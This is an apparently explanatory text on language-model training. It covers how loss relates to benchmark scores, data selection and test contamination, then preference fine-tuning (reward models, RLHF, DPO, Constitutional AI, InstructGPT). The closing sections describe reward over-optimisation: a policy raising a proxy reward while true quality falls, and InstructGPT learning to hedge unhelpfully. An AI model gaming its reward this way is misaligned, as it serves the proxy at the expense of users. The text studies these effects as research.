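Most of the fall in the loss occurs between the first two columns, but accuracy is still only 11% in the second. On a test of a hundred such questions, the weakest model would probably get none right, and someone who looked only at the scores would see no progress. The loss then falls by another 0.17, and accuracy rises by almost fifty percentage points.

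In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models stay near chance up to a certain size and then improve sharply, which became known as emergent abilities. If developers cannot predict these jumps, they may learn what a model can do only after training it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, as in the table. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some jumps are real, and that certain abilities appear only when the loss drops below a threshold.

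Replacing accuracy with a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, can test whether a sudden jump in a benchmark score comes from the scoring method. If the smoother measure improves steadily across small models, the jump comes from the scoring, and results from small models can help predict it. If the measure also stays flat and then changes abruptly, those results provide no advance warning. Results differ by task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which changing the measure removes the jump and other work in which the jump persists.

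A smooth loss curve is also compatible with real jumps in ability. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones they use most often. Each new skill lowers the total loss only a little. If how often each skill is useful follows a power law, the loss does too, even though the network learns every skill suddenly. Scores on a benchmark that depends on one rare skill would then jump when the model learned it. The theory held up on artificial datasets, but the evidence from language models is tentative.

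Multiple-choice tests also weaken the relation between loss and score because they take the most probable option as the model's answer, according to an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong answer 0.35, it fails the question. It still fails if the right answer rises to 0.34 and the wrong one stays at 0.35. But it passes if the right answer stays at 0.30 and no wrong answer is above 0.25. Accuracy therefore depends on the probabilities of the individual wrong answers, which the loss on the correct text does not measure separately.

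### What controlled comparisons have found

The clearest evidence for a tight link comes from Qin and colleagues' models. Some were trained on fresh text with no repeats. Others were trained on the same text repeatedly, in some cases dozens of times, or on paraphrases of it that a small language model had written as questions, tables and other formats. When benchmark results were plotted against the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, all the runs fell on one curve, regardless of model size or data strategy. A model that reached a given loss by training on repeated text did about as well as one that reached it with new text.

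Lourie, Hu and Cho reached a much less favourable conclusion using the models of Gadre and colleagues. They looked at 46 tasks one at a time and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

They also found that the choice of held-out text could reverse a comparison. When the loss was measured on C4, a web corpus, models trained on RedPajama, another web corpus, did better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, than models trained on C4 did at the same loss. When the loss was measured on computer code, the order reversed. A likely reason is that part of a model's low loss on text resembling its training data comes from familiarity with the source.

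Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two networks with about 3 billion weights each on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide one had 128 layers, and the deep one had 512 narrower layers. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the two models' benchmark averages were almost identical (52.2 and 52.3). The wide model did better on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and worse on GSM8K (35.3 against 38.1).

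Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed a single setting in pretraining and looked at the result after fine-tuning. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

new weight = weight after the gradient step − learning rate × λ × old weight

The usual value of λ, 0.1, gave the lowest loss (2.609) for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 140 training tokens per weight. A value of 0.3 gave 2.621, and 1.0 gave 2.706. But after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better on average than the one trained with 0.1, and the 0.3 model did best. The setting with the lowest loss was also the best for fine-tuning in only one of five groups of models. A lower loss still tended to go with better results, but it was an unreliable way to choose between models.

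The length of pretraining can have a similar effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of instruction tuning to saved versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

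The researchers' explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. In experiments with much smaller models, they added random noise of the same strength to the weights, and perplexity rose more in the models that had trained for longer. At first, extra training improves a model faster than it makes the model fragile. Later, the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and perplexity measured after adding noise starts to rise with further training. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate disturbs the weights less, but it also limits what the model can learn from the new data. The researchers did not see the decline in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It may not have reached the point where the decline begins, because it was trained on far fewer tokens per weight, or larger models may be more robust.

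### Why the results differ

The studies varied different things and scored their models at different stages.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | Base models, averages | One curve |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Size, training corpus | Base models, task by task | 18 of 46 tasks predictable |
| Chen and Wei | Depth, width, learning rate | Base models, average and single tasks | Lower loss, equal average |
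| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | Fine-tuned models, average | Lowest loss not best in 4 of 5 groups |
| Springer and colleagues | Length of pretraining | Fine-tuned models, averages and single tasks | More training, about 2% worse |

Training data explain part of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues drew all their text from one corpus, and even the paraphrases restated documents that the models had been trained on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues claim that loss fully captures capability as long as the data stay fixed. They rely on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the relation held across changes in size, settings, architecture and even tokenizer. It does not hold when the corpus changes, because a model trained on more code can be better at programming but no better at predicting web pages. Loss is therefore less useful for choosing between datasets, and developers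 often use benchmarks instead.

Averaging over tasks also makes scores easier to predict, because irregular results on single tasks partly cancel out. The 39% figure and the successful forecast by Gadre and colleagues can therefore both be correct, even though they come from the same set of models. Qin and colleagues also reported averages, and for hard tasks such as GSM8K they measured how well the models predicted the correct solution, because models of that size get almost no answers right. Their single curve is good evidence about general ability at a small scale, but weaker evidence that anyone could forecast a large model's GSM8K accuracy from its loss.

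The range of losses in a study can also make the link look stronger or weaker. Loss differs so much between models of 14 million and 600 million weights that its effect outweighs most other differences. Han and colleagues compared models whose losses differed by as little as 0.012. With a gap that small, a modest difference in some other property can determine which model scores higher. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend in one collection of models but did find one in another collection with a wider range of losses.

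The two fine-tuning studies contradict Qin and colleagues less than they seem to. Before fine-tuning, Han and colleagues' three models with losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 averaged 61%, 60% and 56% on a set of common benchmarks, in the order that the loss predicts. Springer and colleagues' base model also improved on every task they tested. In both studies the order changed only after further training, so the loss tracked the base models' performance but not how well they adapted to new data. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, and their models were small, so the size of the effect in a leading commercial model is unknown.

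Chen and Wei's result is harder to reconcile with the others, because their two models were base models with identical training data. But the deep model trained at twice the learning rate of the wide one. When trained at the same rate, the deep model averaged 49.4, well behind the wide one. The comparison also used training loss rather than loss on held-out text, and the data are private. The result suggests that architecture can affect reasoning scores in ways that the loss doesn't reflect, but establishing this would take repeated runs with matched tuning.

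### Signs that a forecast is failing

The most direct check is to fit the curve without the largest model that the budget allows, then see whether it predicts that model's result. Lourie, Cho and colleagues did this when comparing two designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. They fitted the curves at 4 million and 34 million weights and checked them at 134 million. Such tests take little compute by the standards of the field. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

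The tuning runs can also show warning signs. As models grow, more of the random settings should give a loss close to the best one. This happened with pre-norm, but with post-norm the improvement was slight, and a second cluster of runs remained stuck at a worse loss. If runs follow the post-norm pattern, the developer may not have found the best settings for the small models and is likely to have trouble finding them for the large one.

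A forecast is also suspect if it changes with an assumption that the data cannot settle. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested when each design had its own value of E, but not when the two shared one value. Lourie, Cho and colleagues preferred pre-norm because it did better within the range they measured and was easier to tune, and they gave little weight to where the curves ended up.

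A developer can check whether the loss is a fair substitute for benchmark scores by plotting one against the other for all the small models. In the comparison of the two designs, the points fell on a common trend. If they had split into separate curves, equal losses would not have meant equal ability. The plot needs tasks that small models can already do to some extent, such as the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, because scores close to guessing give little indication of where the curve will go. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts of accuracy are dependable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

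None of these checks would detect a base model that responds badly to fine-tuning. To detect one, developers have to fine-tune several candidates in the same way and compare the results, as Singhal and colleagues did for coding agents. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, performance declined for versions trained on more than about 2.5 trillion tokens, although the base model's scores had shown no sign of a problem.

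## Choosing training data by benchmark results

Developers can choose a corpus by benchmark results instead of by loss. They train a small model on each candidate corpus with the same architecture and settings, give all the models the same tests, and train the large model on the corpus whose small model scored best. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open model, gives a reason not to choose by training loss: a lower loss suggests only that a corpus is easier to learn.

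### Filtering the web

The teams behind two web corpora from 2024, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, judged data quality by benchmark results. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared ways of cleaning and filtering Common Crawl and combined the best ones to produce DCLM-Baseline. Their trials targeted MMLU and other benchmarks. Their quality filter is a small classifier whose examples of good text included OpenHermes-2.5, a dataset that developers normally use in post-training. When the OLMoE team mixed DCLM-Baseline with parts of an older corpus, scores rose clearly on all three benchmarks the team tracked, most of all on MMLU. FineWeb-Edu keeps web pages that a different classifier rates as educational.

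Olmo 3 used a longer version of the same process. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They filtered out most of them with rules against spam, very short pages and non-English text, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They sorted these by topic and quality, again judging quality with a classifier that favoured pages resembling questions, answers and chatbot conversations. They included the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst. In a trial that drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% of pages worked better than using the top quarter once.

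The team kept ready-made exercises out of pretraining, partly because they affect benchmark results so strongly that they would have hidden the differences between other data sources.

### Adding exercises in mid-training

The team used the exercises in mid-training instead. To test a dataset, they usually trained a pretrained model on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with the same pretrained model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

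One candidate dataset consisted of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit discussions on academic subjects. Training on it raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 and ARC from 78.1 to 80.7, but GSM8K fell from 22.4 to 21.2 and HumanEval from 16.0 to 14.5. Because MMLU and ARC are both multiple-choice tests, the model may have improved on them by learning facts or by getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

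For mathematics, the team tested 25 sources in 80 trials and kept five. For one of the five, a program generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Training on these problems and their solutions raised the model's score by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K. The team compared these scores with the model's scores before the trial, not with those of a model trained on more web text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

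The team then added promising datasets to a full mixture of 100 billion tokens. Over five rounds of such mixtures, the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average for the fine-tuned models rose from 35.2 to 37.3. A model trained without the mathematics, code and reasoning data scored 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, and was hardly any better at answering questions. A model trained on a mixture heavy in mathematics and code reached 60.8 on mathematics but lost almost eight points on multiple-choice questions outside science. The final mixture was about 28% web pages, 20% code and 19% mathematics, with the rest made up of question-and-answer data, reasoning examples, instructions and academic PDFs.

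The final models improved in every category between the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training:

| Average score | 7B, pretraining | 7B, mid-training | 32B, pretraining | 32B, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 |
| Programming | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
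| Written answers | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 |

The smaller model's mathematics score more than doubled during mid-training, even though that stage was short. The larger model also improved in mathematics, but the next stage, which trained on long documents, erased about eight points of its gain.

### Whether a small comparison can be trusted

A small model may prefer a different corpus from the large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often this happens. They trained models on 25 corpora, including versions of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. They used three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, for 1,050 models in all. Average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion weights determined which corpus in each pair was really better. They then calculated

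decision accuracy = pairs in which the small models pick the right winner / all pairs

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and random guessing would pick the better corpus in half of them. Using the results of 150-million-parameter models to predict which corpus would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model was correct for about 80% of pairs and took roughly 2% of the larger models' compute. Eight ways of fitting scaling curves to results from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

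The compute needed to predict the better corpus depended heavily on the benchmark. On the easier half of ARC, about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute was enough. HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, needed far more, and BoolQ was almost useless until the models were close to full size. Repeated runs on the same corpus also differed, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some corpora, so a one-point win in a single run is weak evidence that a corpus is better.

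Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to check a benchmark before relying on it. They take a set of models trained with similar compute and calculate

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores in training / mean of those scores

Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and each model's score fluctuates by 0.6 points near the end of training. The signal is the range divided by the mean, or 0.18, and the noise is the fluctuation divided by the mean, or 0.018, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. If scores fluctuated by 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and much of the ranking would be due to chance. Across benchmarks, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone was a poor predictor.

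GSM8K had a ratio of only 1.2, and scores from models with 150 million weights predicted the right winner in 46% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Replacing the number of correct answers with bits per byte on the correct solution raised the ratio to 7.0 and decision accuracy to 76.7%. The same change raised decision accuracy on MBPP from 68.3% to 95.3%.

These gains are smaller than they look, because Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same measure for small and large models. The 76.7% is therefore the accuracy in picking which large model will predict the solutions better, rather than which will solve more problems. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues kept accuracy as the measure for the large models and changed the measure only for the small ones. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but stayed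 near chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

Averaging a model's last few scores helps a little, and dropping some questions can also help. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios made decisions about training data 2.6 points more accurate than using the whole test. Half of the 20 subjects with many mislabelled answers were among the 20 with the worst ratios. The Olmo 3 team applied the same analysis and removed BoolQ because models kept switching between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

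Both studies checked decisions against models of about 1 billion weights, because training 25 much larger models would cost too much. Their figures are weaker evidence about decisions for models with 32 billion weights, and weaker still for a model the size of a leading commercial one. Even a reliable comparison shows only that a corpus raises the score, which can happen for several reasons.

### Practice on the test task

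One reason is contamination, where the training data contain the benchmark's questions or answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines another, training on the test task, where the model practises the format and kind of question without seeing the questions themselves. Developers do this when they put instruction data into pretraining or rewrite web pages as questions and answers. They may also do it unintentionally by choosing data according to benchmark scores.

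The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices. They fitted

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores rise above chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The term θ is therefore the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

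They then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant. This training also lowered the compute at which older models rose above chance on MMLU, from about 10²² operations to 6 × 10²⁰, so part of what looks like a sudden ability depends on familiarity with the task.

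Changing the question format gave the clearest evidence of what the newer models had learned. In the usual version of ARC and HellaSwag, the model never sees a list of options, and the program picks the answer the model considers most probable. Newer models had no significant advantage over older ones in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with four lettered options, as in MMLU, a large advantage appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage on that benchmark disappeared. Skill at choosing a letter could explain the new gap on ARC and HellaSwag, but memorised MMLU questions could not.

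The case is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 problems, about 200 million tokens, teaches mathematics as well as the format, and there was no comparable change of format to separate the two effects. The result shows that older models could catch up with little extra training, but not that the newer models lacked real mathematical ability.

### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for strings from the test. The Olmo 3 team's program samples short word sequences from each mid-training document and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. If one matches, the program checks the neighbouring sequences and removes the document if enough of them also match. The first version missed questions from SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension tests, so the team began matching questions, answers and passages separately.

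The search found entire validation and test sets, often in older instruction collections where benchmark questions had been pasted into templates. Ettinger and colleagues ran the final mid-training with and without the leaked text. Removing it substantially lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and a mathematics test. These drops may overstate how much the leaks had inflated scores, because the program that removed the leaked text also removed legitimate training data, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model scored higher on it without the leaked copy. The researchers cite an explanation from the developers of another open model, who said the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

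String searches miss rewritten questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased test items got past such searches, and other work on leaks through datasets derived from benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore combines exact matching with searches for near-duplicates and for similar meaning. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, which is far less work than checking trillions of tokens. The Olmo 3 team searched only the mid-training and long-document data, reasoning that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Leaked questions may therefore remain in the pretraining data.

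Outsiders can run such a search only if they have the data. *What Carries Forward* (2026) reviewed what developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 model entries. Thirty-seven met its standard for reporting the amount of data, but none met its standard for reporting overlap with tests. A few developers release much more. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model released with its data mixtures, its training code and model versions from every major stage of training. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small, fully open base models.

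A new test that closely matches a benchmark can suggest whether a model was trained on the benchmark's questions, without access to the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI produced GSM1k, about a thousand new problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little drop. A gap can also arise because the new questions are slightly harder. A model trained on the same kind of task does well on both sets, so this method cannot detect training on the test task.

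Researchers can also compare a model's results on tests published before and after its training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two studies in which models often did better on datasets published before their training. But old and new tests may differ in difficulty, and people also write practice material based on public benchmarks, so better results on older tests do not prove that the questions leaked. Because new tests also age, *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation* (2025) provides new editions of its test, including one for 2025 and one for 2026.

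As the GSM8K case shows, finding a leak is not enough to determine how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (2026) aims to estimate the causal effect of exposure to a benchmark, and *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) aims to correct scores for contamination.

### When practice is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task to be cheating, because predicting web pages is different from answering questions and closing that gap is part of making a useful model. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. By contrast, *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation* treats heavy training on the tested task as a form of deception.

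Choosing training data by benchmark results is defensible when it produces an ability that people want and that carries over to new tests. Olmo 3's programming results meet that standard reasonably well. On the programming tasks that guided development, its 32-billion-weight base model scored 39.7 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 36.3. On the programming benchmark that the team had set aside, Olmo 3's lead was wider, at 21.8 to 11.8. In mathematics, Olmo 3 was level with Llama on the tasks that guided development but well behind on the benchmark set aside. The method is hardest to defend when it trains skill at choosing lettered options, which few users need and which stops raising the score when the format changes.

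Even useful practice can make a comparison unfair. If one developer's corpus contains many exercises and another's contains few, their base-model scores do not show which architecture or training method makes better use of compute. After equal practice, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making such practice a default part of benchmarking. This requires the evaluator to fine-tune every model before testing it, and many tasks lack enough suitable practice data.

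## Fine-tuning on human judgements

Most requests to a chatbot, such as for a bedtime story or an apology, have no answer key, unlike the benchmarks that guide the choice of training data. For these requests, developers collect human judgements and convert them into a quantity that training can improve. The classic procedure fine-tunes the base model on good answers, fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

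### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning uses the loss from pretraining on prompts paired with good answers, but counts only the answer:

loss = −(1/M) × Σ ln p(answer token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

M is the number of answer tokens. The model takes the prompt as input, but the prompt tokens add nothing to the sum, so this objective trains the model to answer requests, not to write them.

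Developers can also leave parts of an answer out of the loss. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta model that runs on a personal computer and learns partly from records of a larger model working with simulated email and calendars. The developers exclude from the loss any step they consider undesirable, such as a bad tool call, even if the larger model went on to finish the task.

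Writing good demonstrations takes skill and time. People can often compare two answers more easily than write an expert one, and the rest of the procedure relies on such comparisons.

### Reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs this number. To fit it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

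p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

loss = −ln p(the person's actual choice)

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person chooses A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. With equal rewards, the loss is 0.69 either way. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer does not change it.

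Human judgements are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a test that split the labelers into groups, reward models predicted 72% of the preferences of labelers whose judgements they were trained on, and 70% of the preferences of other labelers.

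To collect many comparisons efficiently, the researchers had each labeler rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, but these pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model trained on them as separate examples overfitted in a single pass through the data. The researchers prevented this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

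The language model now writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(answer) − β × ln [p(answer) / p₀(answer)]

Here p is the answer's probability under the current model, p₀ is its probability under the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable, the logarithm is 3.0, and a β of 0.1 lowers the answer's reward by 0.3.

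*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so without a penalty the language model can drift towards unusual text that happens to score well. The penalty also preserves variety, because the reward alone is highest when the model always gives the single top-scoring answer.

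Developers cannot apply ordinary gradient descent directly because an answer consists of discrete token choices. They use a reinforcement learning algorithm instead. The usual choice at first was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates the direction of improvement from sampled answers and limits the size of each update.

### Direct preference optimisation

This setup is complicated, since it involves several models and has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it by starting from the exact solution to the penalised objective:

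p*(answer) = p₀(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally probable at first, and their rewards differ by 1, the best model with β = 1 gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 88% of the time, because the weaker penalty gives the reward more influence.

Z is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

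r = β ln [p*(answer) / p₀(answer)] + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − β ln [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Training starts with p equal to p₀, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.63. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers this loss by ordinary gradient descent, with no separate reward model and no sampling. The gradient is largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

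The two methods reach the same optimum only if the Bradley–Terry formula holds and there are enough comparisons to determine the reward. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which may differ a lot from what the model now writes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning so that the reward applies to the model's current answers. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

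DPO does not require human judgements. Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3 mainly to improve abilities such as reasoning, where training the model to imitate more good answers no longer helped. They paired each good answer with a clearly worse one from a weaker model, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.

### AI feedback

A language model can also make the comparisons, guided by written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this to make a model less harmful. The researchers gave harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, to a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered, criticised its answer according to a principle, and rewrote it, often several times with different principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

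Next, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the combined data and ran reinforcement learning as usual. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels of harmlessness that such training typically needs.

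Crowd workers compared the resulting model with models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and judged it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers had favoured evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model had learned to give them. For the new comparison, the researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, an instruction that favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

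### InstructGPT

InstructGPT was the turning point for training on human judgements because it showed that a small amount of such training could matter more to users than a large increase in model size. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without labels. For the largest model, the final training run took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

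Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. Most of the test prompts came from people already using instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result was similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences.

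Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by adding a term to the objective:

reward − drift penalty + γ × average of ln p(pretraining text)

The new term is the pretraining objective, weighted by γ. Adding it improved scores on every benchmark. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty instead worked less well, because it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

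The lower benchmark scores probably mattered little to OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time when comparing it with two versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on a large collection of public benchmark-style tasks.

### Why a more useful model can be a worse predictor

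During fine-tuning on demonstrations, InstructGPT's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes anyway, because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. The algorithm optimised the next-token loss, but the researchers chose the final version by its reward-model score and reported human preference as their main result.

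An example from the InstructGPT paper shows why next-token loss and human ratings can diverge. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote a story. On a web page, a list of writing exercises might well continue with more prompts, as GPT-3's output did.

The formula for the optimum shows how reinforcement learning can make prediction worse. In the earlier example, "tea" follows the phrase 75% of the time and "coffee" 25%, and a base model that predicts this perfectly has an expected loss of 0.56. If the reward is higher by 1 for "tea" than for "coffee" and β is 0.5, the optimal tuned model produces "tea" 96% of the time, and its expected loss on ordinary text rises to 0.82.

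Fine-tuning worsens calibration in the same way. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 75% are right about 75% of the time. If "tea" and "coffee" were rival answers to factual questions, "tea" might be right in 75% of cases. The tuned model would give "tea" a probability of 96%, because its probabilities now reflect reward as well as frequency, but "tea" would still be right only 75% of the time.

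The tuned model can nevertheless be more useful. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should have learned about it, but an assistant should not assert it in half of its answers to questions about it. How much calibration real models lose depends on their rewards and training. Ouyang and colleagues offer only a hint about this, from a test for stereotypes in which their instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs, whether or not the outputs were stereotyped.

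### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model also learns the quirks of the judgements it is trained on. InstructGPT, for example, learned to hedge. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI had told the labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model picked up a preference for hedging from them.

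Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is trained too far against an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores the large one gave the answers.

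The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

true reward = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β come from the fit, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

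| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

The same thing happened without any change to the weights, when a program generated n answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this method, d × (α − βd), using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

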